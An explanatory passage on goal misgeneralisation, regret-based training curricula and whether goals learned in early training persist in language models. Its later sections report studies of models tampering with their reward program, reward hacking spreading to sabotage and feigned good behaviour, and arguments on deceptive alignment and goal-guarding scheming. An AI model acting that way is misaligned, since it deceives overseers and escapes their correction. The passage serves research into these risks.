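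$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon$$

and

$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{later}}) < \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{later}}) - \beta C$$

The proof constructs a policy that follows the proxy in every level. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and more than $C$ in distinguishing ones. It can lose at most 1 in each distinguishing level, and these make up only a share $\alpha$ of training, so its average training loss is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance. After training, it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of the levels.

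If $\alpha = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner fails in one training maze in a hundred, so it averages 0.99 and passes. A mouse that always looks for the cheese but gets lost in three mazes out of a hundred averages 0.97 and doesn't pass. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, the mouse that passed averages 0, while the one that didn't still averages 0.97.

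Raising $\alpha$ just above $\varepsilon$ doesn't solve the problem, because a policy can still concentrate its whole permitted loss on the distinguishing levels. In this example, it can give up a share $\varepsilon/\alpha$ of the return on those levels. A mouse can still pass while running to the empty corner in half of those mazes if $\alpha = 0.04$, or in a fifth of them if $\alpha = 0.1$.

The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on the network and the learning algorithm, and in practice no one knows $\varepsilon$ in advance.

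### Judging a policy by its worst levels

An average over training levels can hide a rare failure, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend a different objective called minimax expected regret. It scores each policy by its average regret on whichever mix of levels is worst for it, and looks for the policy with the lowest score:

$$\min_\pi\,\max_\Lambda\;\text{Regret}(\pi;\Lambda)$$

They proved that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best true return on any later mix of the same levels. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of zero has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on the worst mix, and therefore on every other mix.

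The share $\alpha$ doesn't appear in this result. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 in any maze where the cheese isn't in the corner, so it fails the test by a wide margin even if only one maze in a million is like this. But the test is demanding, because a mouse that always gets lost in the same few mazes also fails, however good it is in the others. A mouse that has a 2% chance of getting lost in each maze passes at $\varepsilon = 0.02$. The theorem guarantees a good outcome if training succeeds at this harder task, but it doesn't show that training can.

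It also assumes that training can include distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them, though a designer may well have overlooked such unusual cases when writing the reward. If the agent can't see the whole level, the guarantee is looser, because even the best policy may then have some regret.

Choosing the levels with the lowest return, instead of the highest regret, doesn't work. No policy can earn anything in a maze where the cheese is walled off, so choosing by low return favours these mazes. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, unsolvable mazes filled about 80% of the training store in most runs, whereas about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner are unsolvable. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. Choosing by high regret avoids this problem because regret is zero in unsolvable mazes.

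### Random levels in three grid worlds

The experiments used three worlds on a 13-by-13 grid. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and reaching either one ends the episode. The third is a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10%, kept it fixed within each run, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. They also included runs with no distinguishing levels and runs with only distinguishing levels.

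Under domain randomisation, which draws levels at random from the mix, agents pursued the proxy in the corner world and in keys and chests until $\alpha$ reached about 10%. In the dish world, they stopped at about 1%. The agents that failed still did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy in distinguishing levels, so incompetence doesn't explain the failures.

In the corner world, a run of 200 million steps covered about 1.6 million mazes. When 1% of mazes had the cheese outside the corner, the agent saw roughly 16,000 of them, but it still hadn't learned to look for the cheese reliably.

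These thresholds vary with the task and with how the agent observes it. In CoinRun, 2% was enough for a great improvement, while the dish world's threshold depended on how the researchers presented the dish. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking one kind of object. The main experiment marked the cheese in one grid and the dish in six identical ones, to make the dish easier to learn. With only one grid for the dish, agents were fairly robust even when $\alpha$ was small, and adding more grids made domain randomisation fail more often. A designer therefore can't assume that a share that is safe in one task will be safe in another.

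Longer training helped a little. In the dish world with $\alpha = 0.1\%$, agents still pursued the dish after 200 million steps but gradually stopped after that. The levels and the reward stayed the same, so the proxy faded under the same kind of training that had produced it. At lower shares, agents trained for 1,500 million steps still did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. This doesn't show that the proxy was permanent at those shares, because in the simple model of the mouse's leaning, the time needed is proportional to $1/\alpha$, so the same correction would take over 2,000 million steps at 0.01%. The longer runs used only three random seeds per condition.

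### Choosing levels by regret

A designer can't calculate the worst mix of levels for a neural network, but a program can search for levels with high regret while the agent trains. Dennis and colleagues introduced this approach in 2020 with a method called PAIRED, in which an adversary keeps adapting the training levels to raise the agent's regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two later methods. Prioritised level replay (PLR) keeps a store of levels, 4,096 in these experiments, and alternates at random between two operations:

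1. **Search.** Generate a batch of new levels from the training mix, let the agent play them without learning, and estimate its regret in each. Levels with high regret replace ones with low regret in the store.
2. **Practice.** Draw levels from the store, favouring those with high regret, train the agent on them and update their estimates.

ACCEL adds a third operation after each round of practice. It copies the levels the agent has just played, makes a dozen small random edits, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's start, and stores the edited copies with high regret.

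Suppose the mouse has mastered the route to the corner and $\alpha$ is 1%. Its regret is near zero in ordinary mazes and near 1 in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. Each batch of 256 new mazes contains on average two or three where the cheese is elsewhere, and the program adds all of them to the store. They could fill it after about 1,600 batches. The mouse would then be practising almost entirely on mazes that make up 1% of the mix. Once it learns to find the cheese, its regret in those mazes falls, and the program replaces them with mazes the mouse now finds hard.

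PLR depends on finding distinguishing levels by chance. At $\alpha = 0.001\%$, a whole run would generate only about 30 of them, less than 1% of the store. ACCEL can make more of them by editing the ones it finds. In the main experiments, its edits never moved the cheese from the corner or off the dish, so it still had to find a first example by chance. In a variant that could move the cheese anywhere, or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation even with $\alpha = 0$.

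In the corner world, every regret-based method was robust at 1%, where domain randomisation failed, and some remained robust at lower shares. When ACCEL was given the exact best possible return for each level, it was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested. This strongly supports the idea behind the theorem, though only in small grid worlds. The individual agents that the researchers examined closely in the corner world also failed to reach the cheese in some places. The extra search roughly doubled the running time, but the comparison of long runs in the dish world suggests that spending the same time on more random levels would have achieved less.

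### When regret estimates mislead

Exact knowledge of the best return is rarely available. In keys and chests, the program had to check 21,600 possible orders of collection for each level to calculate it. The practical alternative is to estimate regret as

$$\text{highest return ever seen in the level} \;-\; \text{current average return}$$

This estimate works in the corner world if the mouse sometimes reaches the cheese by chance, because a single success shows what was possible. It fails if the agent never does better than usual. Suppose an agent in a level with 10 keys and 3 chests spends most of its time on keys and never opens more than its usual one chest. Its estimated regret is zero, although it could have opened all three. In an ordinary level with 10 chests, the same agent opens two on average and once opened three, so its estimated regret is 1. The program therefore keeps the ordinary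 level and discards the one that would have corrected the agent.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found this kind of bias in keys and chests, where distinguishing levels have so few chests that an agent is unlikely to get a high return by luck. With estimated regret, the program no longer favoured distinguishing levels, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. Copying levels seems to have made the problem worse in ACCEL than in PLR, because ACCEL also copied the wrong levels. An alternative is to train a separate policy to estimate the best return, but that helps only if the second policy doesn't share the first one's proxy.

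### Difficulty and distinguishing levels need separate schedules

A curriculum can therefore vary the difficulty of the levels independently of how many of them distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. CoinRun's levels were varied and full of obstacles, but the coin was always at the end. Making such levels harder would produce a more skilful agent with the same proxy. A three-by-three maze with the cheese in a random place is very easy, yet it still distinguishes the goal of reaching the cheese from that of reaching the corner. A designer who wants an easy first stage can shrink the mazes and keep the cheese's position random.

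Curricula that adapt to the agent's success can even remove distinguishing levels. Suppose a mouse seeks the corner and never finds cheese placed elsewhere. Its success rate would be zero in every distinguishing maze, so a designer using the success band of Florensa and colleagues would discard them all as too hard. Choosing mazes by learning progress would also neglect them, because the mouse would not improve there, and CURROT would never include them, because the mouse would not meet the required performance standard.

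A regret-based curriculum with accurate estimates would do the opposite, because a solvable maze in which the agent always fails has the highest regret. It can therefore correct a proxy goal from earlier training that a rule based on success rates could leave in place. This difference matters most when the agent is already competent, because its remaining failures are then more likely to come from the wrong goal than from a lack of skill.

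### Starting without distinguishing levels

Both theorems compare finished policies by their return or regret, regardless of the order of training. To test the effect of order directly, one could train one group of agents with $\alpha = 0$ and then with, say, $\alpha = 10\%$, and another group with $\alpha = 10\%$ from the beginning, until both had seen the same number of distinguishing levels. None of the studies discussed here made this comparison.

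The earlier model of a single logistic choice suggests how an early stage without distinguishing mazes might affect later training. Suppose the mouse goes for the cheese in a distinguishing maze with probability $p$, and the corner earns nothing there. The average pull towards the cheese is then $\alpha\,p\,(1-p)$. If the early stage has reduced $p$ to 1%, the pull is at first 25 times weaker than for a mouse with no preference ($p = 0.5$), and the mouse takes about twice as long to reach 99%. If $p$ has fallen to 0.1%, it takes about ten times as long. In this model the early stage only delays the correction, but the delay grows quickly as $p$ falls, and a training run of fixed length may end before the correction is complete.

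The closest experiment changed the reward partway through training but kept the same levels. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained a maze agent for the first two thirds of a 75-million-step run with the cheese placed in a region around one corner of the maze. They then recorded the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and asked GPT-4 which of two attempts was better. For the last third of training, they replaced the original reward with a reward model fitted to about 1,800 of these comparisons.

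The agent did better on fully random mazes than one trained with the original reward throughout, for seven of the region sizes tested. The largest gain came at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, as expected if the final stage contains nothing that distinguishes the two goals. These results show that late training can weaken an established proxy. But no group trained with the new reward from the beginning, so the results don't show whether the early stage made the correction harder.

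Sometimes the situations that distinguish two goals arise only as the agent improves. In a second grid world from Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. The agent learned continuously, and the world never reset. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long period. Further training eventually corrected the early goal, and the agent learned to leave trees standing when few remained. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent cut down every tree, and with no reward left, it could not learn to do better.

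## Language models trained in stages

The agents in mazes and grid worlds trained on one kind of task, and their goal or reward changed at most once. Large language models train in several stages, each with its own data and often its own objective, so a goal learned early would have to persist through much more later training.

### Which stages form a curriculum

Developers usually train a language model in four stages:

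1. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate sample answers to questions and instructions.
3. In preference training, it learns to give answers that people, or a model of their taste, rate more highly.
4. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, it attempts problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and a program rewards correct answers.

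Not every model goes through all four stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that developers often skip preference training when they can check correctness directly, and that fine-tuning puts answers into a form that a program can grade. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), preference training mostly refines the ranking of behaviours that fine-tuning has already made available.

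This sequence isn't a curriculum as Bengio and colleagues define it. In their definition, the weights of the examples change but the loss stays the same, whereas these stages change the loss too. The weight of the pretraining text also drops to zero when pretraining ends, and predicting text is not an easy version of solving checkable problems. A curriculum in the strict sense can exist only within a stage, for example when developers sort the pretraining text by difficulty or gradually make the reinforcement learning problems harder.

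The order of the stages can still matter. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared models that had reached the same accuracy through different kinds of training and found that they responded very differently to later reinforcement learning. The paper's explanation, which also applies to other reinforcement-learning agents, is that an earlier stage changes the data from which the model later learns.

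### Scheduling difficulty

Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO. The model answers each problem several times, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. As with the robots' starts, a problem teaches nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. For a model that solves a problem with probability $q$ and makes $n$ attempts, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is

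$$1-q^n-(1-q)^n$$

With eight attempts, this is 99% when $q = 0.5$ but only 8% when $q = 0.01$. Most attempts at very hard problems are therefore wasted, as they were at the far end of the corridor.

Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, sorted problems into four levels, from trivial to hard, and moved the training gradually up the levels. Number the levels $k = 0$ to $3$. At step $t$ of $T$, their Gaussian schedule draws from level $k$ with a probability proportional to

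$$\exp\left(-\frac{(x_t-k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad x_t = 3\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\beta}$$

The centre $x_t$ moves from the trivial level to the hard one, $\beta$ sets how quickly it leaves the easy levels, and $\sigma$ sets how much neighbouring levels overlap. With $\beta$ and $\sigma$ both at 0.5, 88% of the problems are trivial at the start, 77% are medium and 17% hard halfway through, and 88% are hard by the end. This is close to a continuation method because the objective changes smoothly and passes through every level of difficulty.

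The cosine schedule changes the mix more slowly. It starts with trivial, easy and medium problems in the ratio 3:2:1, reaches an even mix at the midpoint, and ends with easy, medium and hard problems in the ratio 1:2:3.

How easy a problem is depends on the model and on how long its answers can be. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) sorted about 15,000 problems by whether a model solved them never, sometimes or always, and found that switching to another model moved 32% of them to a different group. Letting one model write answers four times as long cut its share of hard problems from 33% to 11%. A developer can also keep a hard problem and make it easier. In the second stage of training described in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), the model receives part of the solution to each hard problem, much as the reverse curriculum started the robot close to its goal.

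### Gains over mixed training

Parashar and colleagues tested their schedules on three kinds of problem. In Blocksworld, the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. In Countdown, it combines given numbers to reach a target, and MATH is a collection of mathematics problems. The table shows how often a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved the hard problems in each:

| Training | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
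|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.1% | 17.6% |
| Hard problems only | 0% | 18.1% | 38.2% |
| All levels mixed evenly | 21–26% | 18.1% | 46.3% |
| One level after another | 5.8% | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Cosine schedule | 0% | 15.8% | 47.6% |
| Best Gaussian schedule | 32.9% | 41.0% | 48.7% |

(The paper gives two figures for mixed training on Blocksworld.)

The gain over mixed training is large in Countdown and small in MATH. But the last row shows the best of three Gaussian settings for each task. In Countdown, the other two settings reached 17.1% and 18.9%, about the same as mixed training. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, mixed training did slightly better than the best Gaussian schedule on hard Countdown problems but much worse on problems outside the training range.

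The Gaussian schedule also changes how much practice the model gets at each level. With both settings at 0.5, nearly three quarters of the training problems are medium or hard, compared with half in the mixed run. Some of the gain may therefore come from the choice of problems rather than their order. The cosine schedule is a fairer test of order because, over a whole run, it uses all four levels equally often, as mixed training does. It did slightly better than mixed training on MATH, slightly worse on Countdown and far worse on Blocksworld.

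In a more controlled study, *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from any order. They used artificial arithmetic problems and logic puzzles whose difficulty they could set exactly. They trained six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on the easier levels, then tested them on harder levels left out of training. Each order received the same number of updates. On the longest chains of arithmetic, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters solved 3% of problems before training, 27% after random order and 28% after easy-first order. Hard-first and mixed-range schedules gave similar results. Mordig and colleagues acknowledge that order may affect learning speed, which they did not focus on.

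The effect may be small partly because mixed training already works as a curriculum. The model first improves on problems it can sometimes solve, and this lets it start solving slightly harder ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) finds that this works well when the levels of difficulty are close together, but that large gaps cause long delays. In one set of Mordig and colleagues' problems, the same Llama model started at 59% on the easiest levels and at most 10% on each harder one. Mixed training without any schedule raised its score to at least 94% on every level used in training.

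### Habits left over from easy problems

Parashar and colleagues warn that too much practice on trivial problems can bias a model toward simple patterns and short answers. They cite a model trained on Blocksworld with the cosine schedule, which solved every trivial and easy problem, 15.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The failures on harder problems may come from a bias left over from easier ones, or the model may never have solved enough hard problems to learn from them.

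Another of their results supports the second explanation. When they repeated the cosine schedule with DAPO, a version of GRPO that discards problems whose answers all score the same, success on medium problems rose to 96.4%. The early practice was just as easy, so it can't have made the medium problems unlearnable. Discarding the uninformative problems seems to have supplied the missing learning signal.

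Mordig and colleagues came closer to testing for a habit by measuring answer length. If easy problems had taught the models to stop early, models trained on them first should have given shorter answers to hard problems. Answer lengths were very similar for all training orders. This is some evidence against a lasting habit of brevity, but answers of the same length can use quite different methods.

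Other studies trained separate models on easy and hard problems, so they show what a model learns from each but not whether that learning lasts. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained models on a single problem each. Easy problems strengthened internal features linked to short calculations, while the hardest ones strengthened features linked to wordy filler. Nguyen and colleagues trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on easy, hard or all problems from MATH and then gave them 128 tries at each test problem. On a set of olympiad problems, the original model solved 68.8% at least once, compared with 66.4% for the copy trained on easy problems and 69.9% for the copy trained on hard ones.

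Nguyen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the models' internal features very little. They approximated each trained model by a straight-line extrapolation from its starting weights and measured the error as a KL divergence. The error was at most 0.125 for the models trained with reinforcement learning, but more than 12 for those trained with supervised fine-tuning. These were public models trained on different data, so the comparison is only rough. The result agrees with *RL's Razor*, which found that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the model it started from.

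None of these studies trained a model on easy problems, then on hard ones, and then tested whether it kept a preference that had been rewarded only on the easy problems. Such a test could use a shortcut, such as adding up every number in the question, that always works on the easy problems but sometimes fails on the hard ones. The experimenter would then compare how often this model and a model trained only on the hard problems used the shortcut.

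### Opinions set in an earlier stage

The closest test so far of what persists from an earlier training stage concerns opinions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 11 copies of a Llama model on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. The copies ranged from always giving the Republican answer to almost always giving the Democratic one. They then trained each copy further on answers that were anywhere from 0% to 100% Democratic.

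A second round of fine-tuning removed the earlier preference. When roughly half of the new answers were Democratic, a copy ended up balanced whichever way it had leaned before. But after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, on balanced data, the copies stayed close to where they had started.

The two objectives predict this difference. Suppose that a share $p$ of the training examples for a question favour the Democratic answer, and let $z$ be the model's log-odds of giving that answer. Fine-tuning is best satisfied when the model's probabilities match the data:

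$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The starting preference doesn't appear in this formula. DPO instead measures how far the log-odds have moved from their value $z_0$ at the start of the stage, and its loss is lowest at

$$z = z_0+\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $\beta$ is a setting that limits the movement. When $p = 0.5$ the second term is zero, so the best solution is to keep the old preference exactly as it was. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that gives the Democratic answer 99% of the time needs about 61% Republican examples to become balanced.

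GRPO failed to restore balance in some copies, whatever the mix of answers in the training data. With balanced data, either answer earns the reward half the time, so changing answers doesn't raise the expected reward. With opposing data, changing would raise it, but a model that always gives the same answer gets the same reward every time and so learns nothing.

The first stage could still affect models that ended up balanced. Liu and colleagues instructed such models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the answer that they leaned away from. In models that were neutral after both stages of training, 58% of the answers in question switched, compared with only 7% in models that had leaned Republican after the first stage. One possible reason is that the second group gave firm answers to individual questions, and those answers happened to balance overall.

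These results are strong evidence that a preference can outlast later training on the same questions, and that the training method matters as much as the data. But an opinion on a survey isn't a goal, and the first stage wasn't easier than the second. Balanced data also don't penalise the old preference the way a level that distinguishes a proxy goal from the intended goal penalises the proxy.

### When unwanted behaviour spreads

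Other experiments test whether models carry behavior learned on narrow tasks over to new ones. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a sequence of tasks with flawed rewards. In the first task, a model could earn reward by flattering the user's political views. Later tasks rewarded more serious deception, such as altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers used the most serious task only for testing. In it, the model could edit the program that calculated its own reward.

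"Sycophancy to Subterfuge" (2024) describes an experiment in which language models were trained on a sequence of tasks they could game, beginning with flattering users, and then given a chance to edit the program that computed their reward. Models trained on the sequence edited the program in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without this training never did so in 100,000. Retraining the models not to flatter users made the tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

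This curriculum orders tasks by seriousness, and the experiment shows that learning to exploit small flaws can make a model exploit larger ones. It doesn't show that the order mattered, because the comparison model skipped the whole sequence. The correction targeted only the early tasks, so the experiment also doesn't show whether tampering would have survived training that penalised it directly.

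Learned misbehavior can spread much further than from one flawed reward to another. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) took GPT-4o, which had already been through the usual training stages, and fine-tuned it on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. For the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

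Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers infer that the apparent intention behind the answers matters, not just their content. A model that had only been through pretraining also became misaligned after training on the insecure code, so the effect doesn't depend on the training stages that usually follow pretraining.

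Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse rather than goal-directed, and distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation. The narrow training also came last, so the 20% measures how far its effects spread, not how long they lasted. On persistence, they cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which further training on a smaller number of harmless examples greatly reduced the effect.

### Corrections that depend on the context

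Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested such a correction more thoroughly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions fell to about 0.1% or less, but it was 0.41% when the researchers told the model to format its answers as Python code. Without any of this fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in that format.

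Models from three training runs each answered the eight questions 100 times. About ten of the 2,400 answers (0.41%) were misaligned, and they came from only two of the questions. Earlier work had found rates of up to 65% in a programming context before any correction, so the later training had removed nearly all of the effect, though the standard test would have missed what remained.

Mixing the two kinds of data left far more misalignment than training on them in two stages. When 20% of the examples were insecure code and the rest harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time in the Python format. Insecure code made up a larger share of the two-stage data (6,000 of 16,000 examples), but the final rate was about 50 times lower. The datasets weren't matched for size, so this is not an exact test of order, but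 it suggests that the effect of the early stage faded and that the latest training had the most influence.

The conversations contained few cues that resembled the insecure code, so they provided little training signal to change the model's behaviour when such cues were present. The model is in a similar position to the maze agent that learned to value red and was then trained only on blue and black crosses.

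Much more remained in a study at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) first gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in real training environments that rewarded this cheating. The model learned to cheat, and *Avalon-M1* (2026) notes that this generalised to sabotage and to pretending to behave well.

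Dubiński and colleagues report that the researchers then applied safety training with prompts that resembled ordinary conversations. Misaligned behaviour disappeared in tests that resembled conversations, but in tests where the model acted on its own over many steps, it still showed up to 70% of the effect it had shown before safety training. That is the largest figure among several tests, so the typical figure was smaller.

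This is the best evidence from language models that an unwanted tendency learned in one stage can survive a later one. It is weaker evidence that the tendency would survive training on the target task, because the safety training did not cover the kind of task where the tendency remained. A direct test would extend the same safety training to that kind of task, then measure again how often the tendency appears on new tasks of that kind.

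Changing the first stage worked better. MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the later misalignment by 75% to 90% by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, a method called inoculation prompting. The model could still learn to cheat, but cheating no longer had to count as a violation of what its developers wanted. Dubiński and colleagues found that the method can also leave the model with a trigger for misaligned behavior. In one supervised experiment, GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when the training instruction was present, while closely related instructions had no such effect.

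Ordinary learning from narrow contexts is enough to explain what remained in each of these experiments, without assuming that the model protected an early aim on purpose (goal guarding).

### Reports from developers

The report on *Avalon-M1* says that some training environments leaked the answers to their tasks, for example through a program's edit history. The developers inspected the model's attempts throughout the run and merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments. The model may therefore have earned rewards early in the run by methods that later stopped working, much like an agent whose easy stage favours a proxy goal.

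But the developers couldn't compare it with a second model trained only in the repaired environments. Laboratories' public reports on misbehaving agents have the same limitation. They can establish what an agent did, but not whether an early stage of training caused it, because the laboratories don't vary the order of training.

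## Arguments that early goals would persist in more capable systems

So far, early preferences have lasted mostly where later training did little to remove them. Several researchers argue that this could be common in more capable systems, and that such a system might even act to keep an early goal. Pieced together from their writings, the argument has four premises:

1. A simple proxy is enough to succeed in the easy stages.
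2. The system comes to represent the proxy as a goal, something it plans towards, and not just as a set of habits.
3. Later training puts little pressure on that goal.
4. The system's abilities grow faster than training corrects the goal.

If all four are true, training produces a capable system that still pursues a goal from its easy stages. In a stronger version of the argument, the system also understands how training works and behaves well so that training won't change its goal. Both versions rest mainly on reasoning about what training could produce.

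### Proxies from the easy stages

Evan Hubinger, in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, illustrates the first premise with the CoinRun agent's habit of moving right. He expects early training to leave a system with many rough rules like this one. The experiments with shields, coins and keys support him.

But a designer can include levels in the easy stage that distinguish the intended goal from its rivals. A few may be enough, since such levels made a great difference in CoinRun when they were 2% of the training levels. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, expect this to get much harder as the intended goal gets more complex. For each goal that is easier to reach, training must include a situation where that goal fails. If goals with shorter descriptions are easier to reach, a goal that takes $n$ bits to specify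 has $2^n - 1$ easier rivals, about 1,000 for 10 bits and a billion for 30.

These numbers make the problem look harder than it is, because one situation can rule out many rival goals. If each new situation ruled out half of the remaining rivals, about 30 situations would be enough to rule out a billion. The designer would still have to think of situations that rule out so many, which is harder for a goal like "be helpful" than for one like "get the coin".

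In the talk, Hubinger assumes, in the designer's favor, that training eventually becomes so varied that a system can't do well without fully understanding what its designers want. He worries that a system could understand this perfectly and still have a different goal.

### Goals or bundles of habits

For the mouse, "goal" meant whatever best accounts for its choices, but the second premise requires a stronger sense of the word. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained network that itself searches for plans and picks those that score well on an internal objective. If that objective is to reach the right-hand wall, the network will find new ways to get there as its planning improves, whereas a habit of moving right works only where moving right is useful.

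In his talk, Hubinger describes such a system as having three parts, with a model of the world, a planning procedure and an objective. The first two could improve enormously while the objective stayed the same. He adds that real networks may not be structured this way.

Carlsmith, in *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, doubts that a network has a "goal slot" separate from its skills. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars, which he plans to give away. While he works, a machine adjusts his brain to make good stacking more likely. If his goals were separate from his skills, he would become very good at stacking bricks and remain the same altruist. Carlsmith thinks he might well come to love well-stacked walls. If the same heuristics and patterns of attention drive both a person's skills and what he cares about, training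 the skills also changes his goals.

The CoinRun agent gives this objection some support, since its policy and value estimator had learned different proxies. But a messy goal can still last. Carlsmith's other example is an animal rights activist who works for decades in a factory farm, under the same kind of machine, to earn money for the cause. The activist might grow callous towards the animals nearby and still donate the money at the end. As far as anyone knows, the maze agents that kept going for blue objects didn't need a tidy goal slot either. So the objection mainly counts against the idea that a goal stays exactly the same.

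### Slow correction and fast learning

The main reason for the third premise is diminishing returns. A proxy that already works almost everywhere loses the system little reward, so perfecting it would gain little. The mouse's leaning towards the corner shrinks as $e^{-2pt}$, so it fades slowly, though without ever stopping, when the share $p$ of distinguishing mazes is small.

Continued training may therefore overwrite an early aim, as it did for the agent whose rewarded key kept changing. Cold Takes' *Appendices* to an essay on AI takeover, however, predict an eventual takeover if developers keep training more powerful agents by reinforcement learning on varied tasks, even if they test for unintended behaviour and train it away. This forecast depends on what the system can do by the time developers correct its behaviour.

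The fourth premise is about that timing. Hubinger argues that in difficult tasks most of the early improvement comes from understanding the world, because something correlated with the intended goal is easy to find. He notes that developers use far more computation for pretraining, which mostly teaches a model about the world, than for fine-tuning, which mostly adjusts its goals.

Suppose that it takes 100 units of training time on the target mazes before the mouse is clever enough to understand its situation. How much of its early leaning is left depends on $p$:

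| Share of distinguishing mazes | Leaning that remains |
|---|---|
| 10% | less than a millionth |
| 1% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 98% |

With a moderate share of distinguishing mazes, training thus corrects the system's goal long before the system understands what training rewards. Hubinger and colleagues point to two things that affect which happens first in real training: how quickly the system works out what training rewards, and how much each mistake changes its goal. A memory that carries over between episodes would help the system work this out sooner. Ordinary gradient descent changes the goal only slightly after any one mistake, but a more careful training process could call in a person whenever it detected a suspicious failure.

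### Behaving well to keep a goal

If a system comes to understand its training before it acquires the goal its designers intended, it could start to behave as they want in order to keep its existing goal from being modified. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and give three conditions for it. The system's goal must extend beyond the next update to its parameters. The system must know that training is selecting it for some objective, and roughly what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end at some point.

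In their example, a robot runs for five episodes on a three-by-three grid. The designers want it to go to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. They can change its goal only after the first or second episode, and they will if it goes to B. If the robot goes to B in the first episode, it gets there once before the designers make it care about A. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, they leave its goal unchanged, and it can go to B in the last three.

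Good behaviour would also protect the goal from gradient descent. While the system still sometimes acts on its own goal, or misjudges when it is safe to do so, training keeps pressing on that goal. Once it plays along completely, the goal makes no difference to its behaviour in training. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the goal may then "crystallise", meaning that it stops changing except for random drift and any general pressure towards simpler or faster computation. In the mouse's terms, suppose that it acts on its leaning in only a share $s$ of the distinguishing mazes and goes to the cheese in the others. The leaning then shrinks as

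$$c(t) = c(0)\,e^{-2pst}$$

At $s = 1\%$ the correction takes 100 times as long, and at $s = 0$ it never happens.

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* uses the word "schemer" for a system that understands its training and seeks reward in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A goal-guarding schemer does this partly to stop training from modifying its goals. Carlsmith distinguishes the crystallisation hypothesis, that such a system's goals basically stop changing, from a looser claim that they change little enough for the plan to be worthwhile. In the grid, the looser claim can hold even if the robot's goal will probably change. If the goal has a probability $q$ of surviving two episodes of good behaviour, the robot can expect $3q$ visits to B by behaving well first, compared with one if it goes there immediately, so behaving well gets it more visits only if $q$ is above a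 third.

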